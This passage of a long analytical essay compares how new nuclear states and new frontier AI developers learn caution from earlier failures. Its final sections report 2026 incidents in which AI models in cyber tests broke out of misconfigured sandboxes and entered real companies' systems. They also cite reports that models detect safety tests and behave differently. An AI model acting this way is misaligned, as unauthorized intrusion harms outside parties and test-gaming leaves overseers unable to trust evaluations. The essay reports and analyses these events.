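The experience of the two superpowers is an imperfect test of second-hand learning because the same crisis had frightened both. Each could draw on its own experience when it read the other's proposals, whereas a new nuclear state would have to learn from a crisis in which it had taken no part.

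### Help for new arsenals

An experienced nuclear state can also offer its lessons directly to a less experienced one. The United States has done so several times with locks and other safeguards, but it withheld something each time.

The United States first shared its lessons with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech in Michigan. He argued for safety measures that a country could take by itself and that its opponent might copy. The United States had a clear interest in Soviet locks, because a missile launched by a mutinous Soviet officer would probably have been aimed at America. It did not hand over the designs, which were secret and might have helped somebody bypass the American locks. The Soviet Union later had its own coded locks, but it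 is unclear how much they owed to American hints, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with bombs.

France waited longer for American help. In the 1960s American governments refused to assist the French nuclear force because they opposed independent arsenals inside the alliance. President Nixon reversed this policy in the early 1970s, but American law still restricted the sharing of weapon designs. The political scientist Richard Ullman described in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 how officials got around the law. French scientists explained their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were taking the right approach. The advice covered safety as well as better missiles and warheads. By then France had possessed nuclear weapons for about ten years, so it had got through its early period without this help.

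Pakistan is the best-known case. In November 2007 the New York Times reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The money paid for training, night-vision equipment, helicopters and devices to detect nuclear material. The Bush administration also considered providing coded locks but concluded that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. They also refused to let Americans see where much of the equipment went, because they worried that the United States might one day attack the sites or tell India where they were.

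Pakistan developed its own locks instead, and it had its own reasons to tighten control. In 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had sold uranium enrichment technology abroad. Khan and Jacobs report that the scandal pushed Pakistan even further towards central control of its weapons. American advice probably helped, but Kargil and the scandal had already made the government receptive.

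### The case against helping

Safeguards can make a new arsenal more dangerous if they make its owner willing to handle it in riskier ways. Suppose a state keeps its weapons in pieces, with a 0.2 percent chance each year of an accidental or unauthorized explosion. If it assembled them and sent them to bases, the chance would rise to 1 percent without locks or 0.4 percent with them. Locks given by another state would therefore cut the risk by more than half if the recipient was going to assemble its weapons anyway, but double it if the recipient was keeping them in pieces only because it had no locks.

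A helper rarely knows whether the state would have assembled its weapons without help. Let x be the chance that it would have, and assume that it certainly will if given locks. The expected risk is 0.2 + 0.8x percent without locks and 0.4 percent with them, so providing locks lowers the expected risk if x is above 25 percent.

Help may also encourage other states to build weapons, if they conclude that the world will punish a new nuclear state for a few years and then send it equipment. Suppose x is 50 percent, so that the locks reduce risk by 0.2 percentage points a year, and suppose that each additional nuclear state adds 1 point. Then providing the locks does more harm than good if it raises the chance of one more nuclear state by over 20 percentage points. A few locks seem unlikely to have that large an effect, but a large, public programme of help could come closer to it.

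The figures are invented, but the distinction behind them matches what Washington did in Pakistan. A lock may make a bomb both harder to steal and easier to use, while better-equipped guards only make it harder to steal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty draws a similar line. Article I forbids the recognized nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and the Soviet Union meet that test, so the second promise did not prohibit giving them advice. It does apply to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which the treaty treats as non-nuclear-weapon states. Lawyers can argue that a lock does not help such a state "make or acquire"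 a bomb that already exists, but they can also argue that it does help if the lock goes into every new bomb the state produces.

So the states that most need advice are the hardest to advise legally, and the rule that makes it hard is one that two rivals learned to agree on. In remarks that Khan and Jacobs reproduce, Peter Lavoy said that accepting the reality of the weapons should matter more than condemning new nuclear states for breaking the norm, and that established powers must share their experience. His advice is easiest to follow once a state has plainly decided to keep its bombs. Before that, it weakens one of the few penalties that might change the state's mind. But the early danger begins before outsiders can be sure whether a state has made that decision.

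### Lahore and the limits of copying

India and Pakistan copied the superpowers when they signed a memorandum on nuclear risks at Lahore in February 1999. Much of it resembles the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government promised to improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, to tell the other at once about any such incident, and to give notice of ballistic missile tests. They also agreed to consult on nuclear doctrine and to review their communication links.

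The Soviet and American governments needed a terrible fright and nine years of talks to get that far. India and Pakistan got there nine months after their tests, and Kargil followed within weeks. Feroz Khan, who had directed arms control at the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear forces, recalled in *Nuclearization Debates* (2023), a Stimson Center panel discussion, that people had hoped for détente and a quick settlement of the conflict. In his account, positions instead hardened because both sides now had the weapons.

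The men planning Kargil were not the ones who signed the memorandum. The agreement may have failed more because Pakistan's government could not bind its own army than because such agreements are worth little until both sides have been frightened.

Later events fit the idea that each pair of rivals needs its own scare. After the standoff of 2001–2002, India and Pakistan turned two of the Lahore promises into formal agreements, on missile tests in 2005 and on nuclear accidents in 2007. But Khan and Jacobs judge that the two countries' arrangements prevented misunderstandings in peacetime without containing crises. The arrangements also did not prevent India from staying silent for two days after it accidentally launched a missile in 2022. The accidents agreement did not clearly apply to a conventional missile, but the hotlines between the two countries were available.

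Experts in both countries told Khan and Jacobs's project that they were wary of Cold War models. The Indian scholars had good reason to be, because NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact developed their ideas for an enemy with tanks and missiles, while India faced an enemy it accused of using terrorists. No Cold War manual explains how to punish a nuclear state for an attack by gunmen it disowns. The vocabulary is also hard to transfer. Ruhee Neog, an Indian analyst on the Stimson panel, pointed out that officials and scholars constantly use "strategic stability" without defining it, although it can mean different things in different places.

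This wariness did not extend to hardware. Khan and Jacobs single out missile defences and battlefield nuclear weapons as the most destabilizing of the technologies entering South Asia. The superpowers developed both during the Cold War and later came to doubt them. They agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, partly because a country that feels protected may take more risks and its opponent will build more missiles to get through. They withdrew most of their battlefield nuclear weapons from service after 1991. India is nevertheless working on missile defences, and Pakistan has a battlefield nuclear missile. Latecomers can see such weapons in parades and brochures more easily than they can find the reasons for giving them up, which are in memoirs and negotiating records.

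India and Pakistan might fairly reply that they know this history and that their circumstances differ. India also has China to consider, and Pakistan faces a larger conventional army, as NATO believed it did when it deployed battlefield nuclear weapons. But Khan and Jacobs found both countries acquiring new weapons without much strategic forethought.

### Four states without a Cuba of their own

Britain, France, Israel and South Africa are the best test of whether each new nuclear state needs its own crisis to learn caution. None of them has had a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, but that alone does not show that they were cautious. The comparison below dates each state from its first test or its probable first weapon.

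| State | Early period | Closest approach to a nuclear crisis | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1952–1962 | Khrushchev's threat over Suez, 1956 | Used force at Suez; no nuclear threat to gain territory |
| France | 1960–1970 | A military revolt in Algeria, 1961 | Left NATO's military command; no nuclear threat to gain territory |
| Israel | Late 1960s to late 1970s | The war of October 1973 | Kept its weapons secret; often used conventional force |
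| South Africa | About 1980 to 1989 | None | Fought in Angola; then dismantled its weapons |

Britain was fairly careful from the start. In 1955 a secret government study, the Strath report, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could kill about 12 million people in Britain, and ministers understood the danger without first going through a crisis. Britain still invaded Egypt the next year, but it used paratroops and conventional bombs.

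The dates also limit what Britain could have learned from others. Its first nuclear decade ended in October 1962, the month of the Cuban crisis, so its early restraint can't have come from that crisis. Any lesson Britain drew from the crisis afterwards came largely from its own experience, because its bombers and missiles had been at high readiness and its ministers had good reason to be afraid.

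Britain had better access to American experience than any other country, but it decided that some of the lessons didn't apply to it. It has shared weapon designs with the United States since 1958. Yet according to a 2007 BBC report, the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, retired in 1998, had no coded lock, and crews armed them with a simple key. The navy had objected in the 1960s that locks would imply its officers might disobey orders.

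France had a different kind of scare. In April 1961 generals in Algeria, then still French, rebelled against President de Gaulle while a nuclear device stood ready at the test site in the Sahara. The French exploded it on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. Many writers have suspected that de Gaulle wanted to keep the device from the rebels, though the motive is disputed. A government might learn from such an episode to guard its bombs, but it would not learn how far to push the Soviet Union. France had little reason to push. After it left Algeria in 1962, it claimed no territory that it might win with a nuclear threat. West Germany and several American divisions stood between France and the Soviet army, even after de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command in 1966.

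Israel came closest to making a serious nuclear threat. On the second day of the October 1973 war, with Syrian tanks advancing on the Golan Heights, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked to begin preparations for a nuclear demonstration. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. The account comes from one witness, an adviser to another minister, who told it decades later. If it is true, Meir was cautious in Israel's first nuclear emergency, before the country had any such experience of its own to learn from. She may have drawn on other states' experience, but she also had other reasons for caution. In 1969 she and Nixon had reached an understanding that Israel would not reveal its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up, and she was waiting for American arms. This caution did not extend to conventional force, as Israel's later raids on Iraq, Syria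 and Iran show.

South Africa, Bell's example of aggression, was the least cautious of the four. If an invasion threatened, it planned to reveal its nuclear weapons so that alarmed Western governments would step in. Nicholas Miller told the Stimson Center panel that Pakistan had used its unannounced capability in much the same way in the late 1980s and early 1990s. South Africa dismantled its six weapons without ever having had a nuclear crisis. That goes further than anything Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis, but learning is a poor explanation, because both the country's leader and its circumstances had changed. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to take its troops out of Angola, and in 1989 F. W. de Klerk became president. He wanted to end his country's isolation, and his government was moving towards a settlement that would probably hand power to its opponents.

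Second-hand learning is therefore hard to find in any of these states. It comes too late to explain Britain's early restraint, and for Israel it is only a possibility. Allied protection is a better explanation, since it accounts for why Britain and France felt little need to threaten anybody. American pressure over Suez showed that a protector can also restrain its allies. But South Africa had no protector, and France behaved much like Britain while keeping its protector at a distance.

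Limited aims explain the most cases. The three states in Cohen's study all wanted to change the status of a territory or a disputed city. Britain and France mainly wanted to keep what they had, and Israel's leaders thought of the bomb as a last resort for survival. This explanation risks being circular, because we judge a state's aims partly by what it did, and a state that never made nuclear threats will look as if it had nothing to gain from them. The evidence is strongest for Britain, because its government was giving up colonies through most of this period.

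If aims are what matter, the second claim is too broad. A new nuclear state that is content with its borders may never need a crisis to make it careful, but one that wants a neighbour's territory may well need its own. It cannot learn from another country's archives how far that neighbour can be pushed.

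## Lessons that were wrong, forgotten or owed to luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Careful governments would produce that record, but so could careless ones with luck. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that governments are overconfident about how well they can control nuclear weapons, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. He wants scholars to take luck seriously as part of the explanation for survival. The Cuban missile crisis fits his argument, because historians took thirty years or more to learn how much the people managing it had not known.

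### What Washington missed in Cuba

In October 1962 American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had sent nuclear warheads to Cuba for its longer-range missiles, but they did not know that it had also sent warheads for short-range weapons. Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2013) list 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft, 98 in all. The cruise missiles could have destroyed the American base at Guantanamo, but American analysts mistook them for conventional coastal defences. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed a Luna launcher by 25 October. Planners knew that it could fire a nuclear warhead, but they still discounted the possibility that such warheads were on the island.

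Former officials such as Robert McNamara learned about the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, described them at a conference in Havana. Soviet commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to fire the longer-range missiles, but they were physically able to fire the short-range ones without them. Scholars disagree about whether they had permission. The Soviet defence minister never signed a draft order that would have let them decide for themselves if they lost contact with Moscow during an American attack, but Gribkov said they had been given that permission orally. The Archive concludes that they would almost certainly have used the weapons against an American landing. That seems too confident, since Moscow expressly forbade it on 27 October. Even so, an officer about to lose his position might have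 fired.

The Soviet Union also sent four submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had flat batteries and surfaced among American ships and aircraft on the night of 27 October. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired cannon past it. According to the National Security Archive, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

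The evidence for this story has gaps. The men who later reported the order had not witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the subject of using nuclear weapons in his only known public talk about that night. The submarine commanders also left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow that December. Soviet leaders therefore seem to have drawn their lessons from Cuba without knowing what may have happened on B-59.

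### What nine clean records prove

The United States used two atomic bombs within a month of its first test, during a war in which its enemy could not retaliate in kind. None of the nine states that followed used a nuclear weapon in its early years. Suppose that each had the same chance p of doing so, and that the nine chances were independent. The probability of nine clean records is then (1 − p)⁹. If p is 28 percent, this comes to 0.72⁹, or about 0.05. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record rules out only chances above 28 percent per state. (The 3/n rule would give 33 percent, but it is inaccurate for numbers as small as nine.)

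Neither assumption is realistic. If the chances differed from state to state, 28 percent would still be the ceiling on their average, though a single state's chance could have been much higher. Dropping independence changes the result more. Most of these states spent their early years in the same Cold War, and if the nine count as only three independent cases, the ceiling rises to 63 percent.

The early period also lasts longer than a decade for most states, if it ends only when their weapons could survive an attack. *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce* estimates how long nine nuclear states took to get from a first device to a missile in a silo, on a mobile launcher or at sea. The times range from 6 to 21 years and average about 15, and only Israel took less than ten. Spread over 15 years, a 28 percent chance is about 2.2 percent a year, a risk that a government could run for a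 long time without noticing.

The record still provides some evidence. Suppose one analyst puts the chance at 1 percent per state and another at 10 percent. The first would expect nine clean records 91 percent of the time and the second 39 percent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the first by about 70 to 30. That is a modest shift for eight decades of evidence, so finding out whether caution prevented nuclear war requires looking at what people did in particular crises.

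### Careful people in the right places

Tertrais (2017) reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?*. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents were not as close to disaster as others claim. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes instead that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying procedure.

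Tertrais and Chatham House disagree less about how people behaved than about whether to call it prudence or luck. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not follow the procedure for a real attack. He was careful, and it was lucky that he was on duty. If nine officers in ten would have acted as he and Arkhipov did, the world would get through five such moments 59 percent of the time. Tertrais would then be right that nearly everyone is prudent, and Chatham House would be right that the outcome was not much better than a coin toss.

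Soviet leaders' orders are a better reply to the luck argument. On 22 October Moscow told its commander in Cuba to prepare to repel an invasion, but excluded the nuclear warheads from the order. Five days later it banned the use of the short-range weapons without its permission. Leaders who were indifferent to the risk would have had little reason to give either order.

Soviet actions in November are stronger evidence. Khrushchev had promised to remove the missiles that Kennedy knew about, but his government planned to leave the short-range weapons in Cuba. On 8 November his envoy in Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, even proposed training Cubans to take them over. Then Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. This led Mikoyan to decide that Cuba could not have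 them. According to the National Security Archive, he told the Cubans in a four-hour meeting on 22 November that the weapons had to go. He had suggested to Moscow that he could blame an "unpublished law" against giving nuclear weapons to other countries. The warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

The United States could not have demanded that the Soviet Union remove the warheads, because it did not know they were in Cuba. Soviet leaders removed them by choice, not through luck. They saw a danger that only they and the Cubans knew about, and acted on it even though this did some harm to an alliance they valued.

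But leaders can't make every decision. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, concludes from American archives that presidents' decisions on the most serious questions of war and peace are almost always carried out. He thinks American fears about nuclear weapons have been out of proportion to the threat, though he admits that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. His finding is reassuring when a president has time to decide and his officers can hear him, but Savitsky was at sea, blinded by searchlights, and had only minutes to decide.

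### The wrong lesson from a crisis

Most American officials drew their main lesson from the Cuban missile crisis without knowing how it had ended. On 27 October President Kennedy's brother Robert privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Only a handful of advisers knew this, and to almost everyone else it looked as though Khrushchev had given way to firm pressure alone. An official who believed that would expect pressure to work again. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, played down the bargain. Twenty years later Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted changing that part.

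States that watched from a distance could also learn the wrong lessons. Pelopidas examined how France interpreted the Cuban crisis over the years and found that some of the sources of overconfidence were especially acute there. This complicates the case for second-hand learning. An onlooker sees a crisis end well without feeling the fear, and may learn mainly that governments can manage crises.

Leaders who overestimate their control of a nuclear crisis may never find out, because no crisis has ended in nuclear war. They lack the regular feedback that lets a weather forecaster notice and correct a habit of overestimating the chance of rain within a month. Each crisis that ends peacefully looks like another success, whether the risk of war was one in a thousand or one in ten.

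Near misses can partly make up for this. Suppose ten crises end without nuclear use. Counting only the outcomes gives an estimated risk of zero. An analyst might instead find that somebody lost control of events in three of the crises, and guess that 10 percent of such episodes lead to nuclear use. This gives a risk of 3 percent per crisis. But the guess may be badly wrong, and the count of episodes is probably too low. Bennett points out that governments keep some close calls secret, so the known ones can establish only a lower bound on the risk. If secrecy hides half the episodes in this example, the risk is 6 percent.

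Leaders also have personal reasons to prefer the flattering lesson. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* names several biases that affect such decisions, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, the habit of trusting a judgement because it seems to fit the evidence neatly. Many new nuclear states have personalist rulers who face few institutional checks, so their biases have more influence on policy. They may also have nobody around them who will say they were lucky.

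Governments can correct some false lessons without a war. Khrushchev gave up his belief in easy nuclear threats, but it took the Cuban crisis to change his mind. War games are a safer method, and one of the few ways a government can deliberately frighten its own officials. In 1983 the defence secretary and the country's top military officer secretly took part in a Pentagon game called Proud Prophet. According to a participant, the players tried limited nuclear strikes to make the other side back down, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Officials afterwards talked less about limited nuclear strikes. A game can't show how a real enemy would behave, but it can expose a plan that works only if the enemy cooperates.

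Beyond doubting particular lessons, Bell and Miller find that neither theory nor history supports the idea that nuclear states naturally learn to moderate their policies, according to a review of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (NDU Press, 2024). Mikoyan's conduct in Havana is good evidence that leaders sometimes learn caution, and quickly, but it is not evidence that they generally do or that their successors will remember.

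### After the frightened leaders have gone

Pelopidas wrote in 2017 that the last elite witness of the Cuban crisis had died. Vladimir Putin was ten during the crisis. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces. In September, after his army had lost ground, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. Russia was not a new nuclear state, since the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb 73 years earlier, but it relied on its nuclear weapons much as Pakistan had at Kargil, to keep others from interfering while it took land.

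The Russian government still repeated the old lesson seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine. On 3 January 2022 it joined the United States, China, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

Russia's actions were more cautious than its threats. It declared Kherson part of its territory on 30 September 2022 and withdrew from the city in November without using a nuclear weapon. Foreign pressure may have helped. In November, China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and the G20 group of large economies, which includes Russia, called them "inadmissible". Defense Priorities argues more generally that governments have come to see nuclear use as off-limits, so a state that broke the taboo would face consequences well beyond the destruction itself. The taboo seems to have held against nuclear use but done little to restrain threats.

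Both sides could take a dangerous lesson from the war in Ukraine. Putin may conclude that his nuclear threats worked, because NATO governments kept their own troops out of the war. But those governments also sent Ukraine weapons that Russia had warned against, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, so they may conclude that he was bluffing. As in South Asia, the outcome is consistent with both conclusions, and each side can keep the one it prefers.

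Organizations forget as well. McNamara announced a more flexible nuclear strategy in 1962, and officials came to believe it had replaced the old plan for a single massive attack. According to Gavin, when James Schlesinger became President Nixon's defence secretary and examined the war plans, he was stunned to find the rigid old plan still there. The policy had changed much more in speeches than in the instructions officers would follow.

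The US Air Force lost careful habits it had once had. In August 2007 crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The air force had taken its bombers off alert in 1991, and its best officers had less reason to make a career of guarding bombs. A task force led by James Schlesinger later found that the air force's attention to its nuclear work had seriously declined. The warheads' safety devices were all still in place, because engineers had built those lessons into the weapons, where they last longer than habits.

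### Treaties that ended and channels that remain

In *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, Miller and Arbatov examine the decline as well as the rise of the agreements that followed the early Cold War crises. A treaty can preserve a lesson after the people who learned it have left office, because it obliges their successors to keep acting on it, though those successors can also end the treaty.

| Agreement | What it did | What became of it |
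|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Gave the two leaders a direct link | Never cancelled |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Limited missile defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Required a day's notice of long-range missile launches | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
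| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Allowed unarmed observation flights | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| New START, 2010 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Russia suspended its part in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The agreements that have lasted only carry messages. The others restricted weapons or let foreigners look at military sites, which costs a government more.

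New START's expiry left the two largest arsenals without any treaty limit. The loss of its inspections may matter as much. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 a year, but they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The officers who had learned to inspect each other's bases have since moved on to other jobs. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did too. Without inspectors, each side would have had to check this by satellite and other intelligence, with which it is much easier to count silos than the warheads on each missile.

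Officials who understand the lessons of the Cold War may still leave a treaty because they want different agreements. The United States gave up the limits on missile defence partly because it had begun to worry about North Korean missiles, and the ban on intermediate-range missiles partly because China had never been bound by it. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, so a treaty between the United States and Russia covers less of the danger than it used to. But neither country had a replacement ready when the old treaties ended.

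The message channels have worked even when relations were bad. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said that it had no duty to warn the United States but had done so 30 minutes before the launch, through the centres that the two countries set up in 1987 to reduce nuclear risks. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a warning. The warning gave an American officer watching the launch some reason not to assume that it was a nuclear attack. The centres did their job even though few of the people involved can have remembered why their predecessors built them.

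The United States and China have less to rely on. Their leaders have had a link since 1998 and their defence ministries since 2008, but China has repeatedly suspended or refused contact when relations were bad. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call in February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments held arms control talks that November, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It did give Washington notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific that September, though no agreement between them required it.

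China's reluctance is understandable, because if American commanders know that a phone call will sort out any accident near the Chinese coast, they may send ships and aircraft closer. Soviet leaders could have made a similar argument against the hotline in 1963, but they had just waited hours for messages during the Cuban missile crisis. Locks on a new nuclear arsenal can likewise encourage leaders to take more risks.

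Experience can also go out of date. *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce* describes research suggesting that more accurate missiles and better missile defences and sensors are making it easier for the United States to find and destroy other countries' nuclear forces, including mobile ones. If so, an established nuclear state could again face the same pressure to fire early as a new one, long after anyone in its government last dealt with that pressure in a real crisis.

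## Whether new AI developers repeat the failures of older ones

A frontier AI developer trains models that are at or near the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are older developers. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Mistral are new entrants that reached or came near the frontier later. As with nuclear states, the two questions are whether these companies become careful only after something goes wrong, and whether each one needs a failure of its own.

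Starting dates are as hard to set for AI developers as they are for Israel or Pakistan. Z.ai, a Chinese company, was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic, but its models came near the frontier later than Anthropic's. The relevant date for learning is probably when a company first had a model that could do serious harm, but outsiders rarely know that date.

### Earlier comparisons with nuclear history

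Nobody seems to have applied the nuclear learning hypothesis to individual AI developers. Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but mostly to answer other questions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works deal with the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

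Two works come close to addressing whether new AI developers repeat the failures of older ones. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) describes how early nuclear reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers controlled with added safety devices. After such devices failed at Chernobyl in 1986, engineers put much more research into reactors that are safe by design. The paper argues that AI developers should adopt this lesson before they have a comparable disaster. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, likens American thinking about nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1962 to current American thinking about AI, and raises the concern that the first major AI catastrophe may come without warning. Both works urge developers to learn from the experience of others, but neither tests whether they can.

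AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Its argument is mainly about treaties and agencies, but the comparison also has limits for studying learning. A government can order a company to stop, but nobody can order a nuclear state to. The AI failures of 2026 were also small and came in quick succession, so they resemble accidentally dropped bombs more than the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers can use them to test whether organizations learn from accidents, but they provide little evidence about Cohen's theory, because no executive is known to have thought that catastrophe was hours away.

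### The breaches of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can attack computer systems. The tester sets up imitation targets and is supposed to cut the model off from the internet. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of these test environments and entered real systems without authorization.

All four companies had used the same contractor, an Israeli firm called Irregular. According to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays reporting by CNBC, Irregular was founded in 2023, has about 35 employees and is one of the few specialists in this work. It had misconfigured its test environment, so the models could reach the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular regards the four companies' breaches as a single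 issue and told the developers about it in late July.

OpenAI had two further incidents. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业，四巨头模型越狱事故均出自同一评测公司* (2026), attributes that test to Irregular as well. No other account confirms this, and the attack came about two months after the tests Irregular described. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond the test environment at two outside testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* identifies them as Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

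OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

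| Developer and event | When it happened | When the public learned | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks; later promised embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic: breaches in Irregular's tests | Spring; accounts differ on the month | 30 July | Halted outside cyber tests; paused riskier training; promised embedded evaluators |
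| OpenAI: breach in Irregular's tests | May | 4 August | Kept working with Irregular and supported its review |
| Meta: breach in Irregular's tests | May | Early August | Began an investigation and promised a full account |
| Google: breaches in Irregular's tests | May | 18 September | Notified the three companies affected and regulators; defended the model's conduct |

Google's case involved two delays. Its model entered three companies' systems in May, but Irregular did not report this until late July, so the people responsible seem not to have known for about two months. Google then waited seven weeks to confirm the breaches publicly, and did so only after journalists asked. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, and more openness the second. According to Huxiu, Google did tell regulators and the affected companies, but those notices don't help other developers, such as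 Mistral, learn from the breaches.

Some security specialists distrust the disclosures. One told Infosecurity Magazine that finding the same problem at three companies at once was either a stunt or a sign that the companies hadn't been paying attention. A company can gain from news that its model is powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But a desire for publicity doesn't easily explain why Google stayed silent for seven weeks.

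### One fault or four lessons

Four developers had the same failure in Irregular's tests, but none could have learned from another's because the breaches happened within weeks of each other, before anybody had disclosed one. The repeated failure therefore doesn't show that each developer needed a crisis of its own, as a new nuclear state might.

The shared contractor also makes the coincidence much less surprising. Suppose a test environment has a 5 percent chance of this kind of fault. The chance that all four developers are affected is then 5 percent if they share one tester, compared with about 6 in a million (0.05⁴) if they use four independent ones. Constantin similarly concludes that the affair is more about managing a supplier than about four companies losing control of four models.

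Irregular's mistake can't explain everything, though. The AI Security Institute ran its own systems, and the attack on Hugging Face was apparently another separate failure, so models got out of three test environments within a few months. Perhaps all three testers had built for weaker models and had not noticed how much better the new ones were at exploiting gaps. If so, the capability was new, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, had no more experience with it than anyone else. Old nuclear states face the same problem when their rivals' missiles improve.

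The weeks after the first disclosure are a better test of whether developers learn from each other's failures. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which relays the BBC, reports that Anthropic ran its own evaluations after OpenAI's announcement and then disclosed its breaches. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face made the July attack public. If the report is right, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for problems of its own, which no nuclear rival did so quickly. Meta, by contrast, learned of its breach from Irregular.

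Deciding what an old fault meant is harder than finding it, and developers had two interpretations to choose from. Constantin calls it a failure of containment, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and behaved as the exercise required. The remedy would then be a better-sealed environment. Google went further and defended the model. According to Huxiu, Google's vice-president for security engineering called the behaviour appropriate because the model stopped each time it recognized that the company was real. Critics replied that entering a company's systems without permission is already an attack.

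Google's reading is more flattering and may be partly true, but the isolation had failed, and only the model's own recognition that the target was real was left to stop it, much as the bomb that fell at Goldsboro had only one working switch. It would have been wrong to conclude from Goldsboro that the one switch was a good enough safeguard.

It is also unclear how reliably a model can tell a test from the real world. In the spring tests, models were told that they were in a simulation but were actually connected to the internet. But in early December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI finds its newer models increasingly able to detect safety tests, and that they adapt their answers when they do. If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

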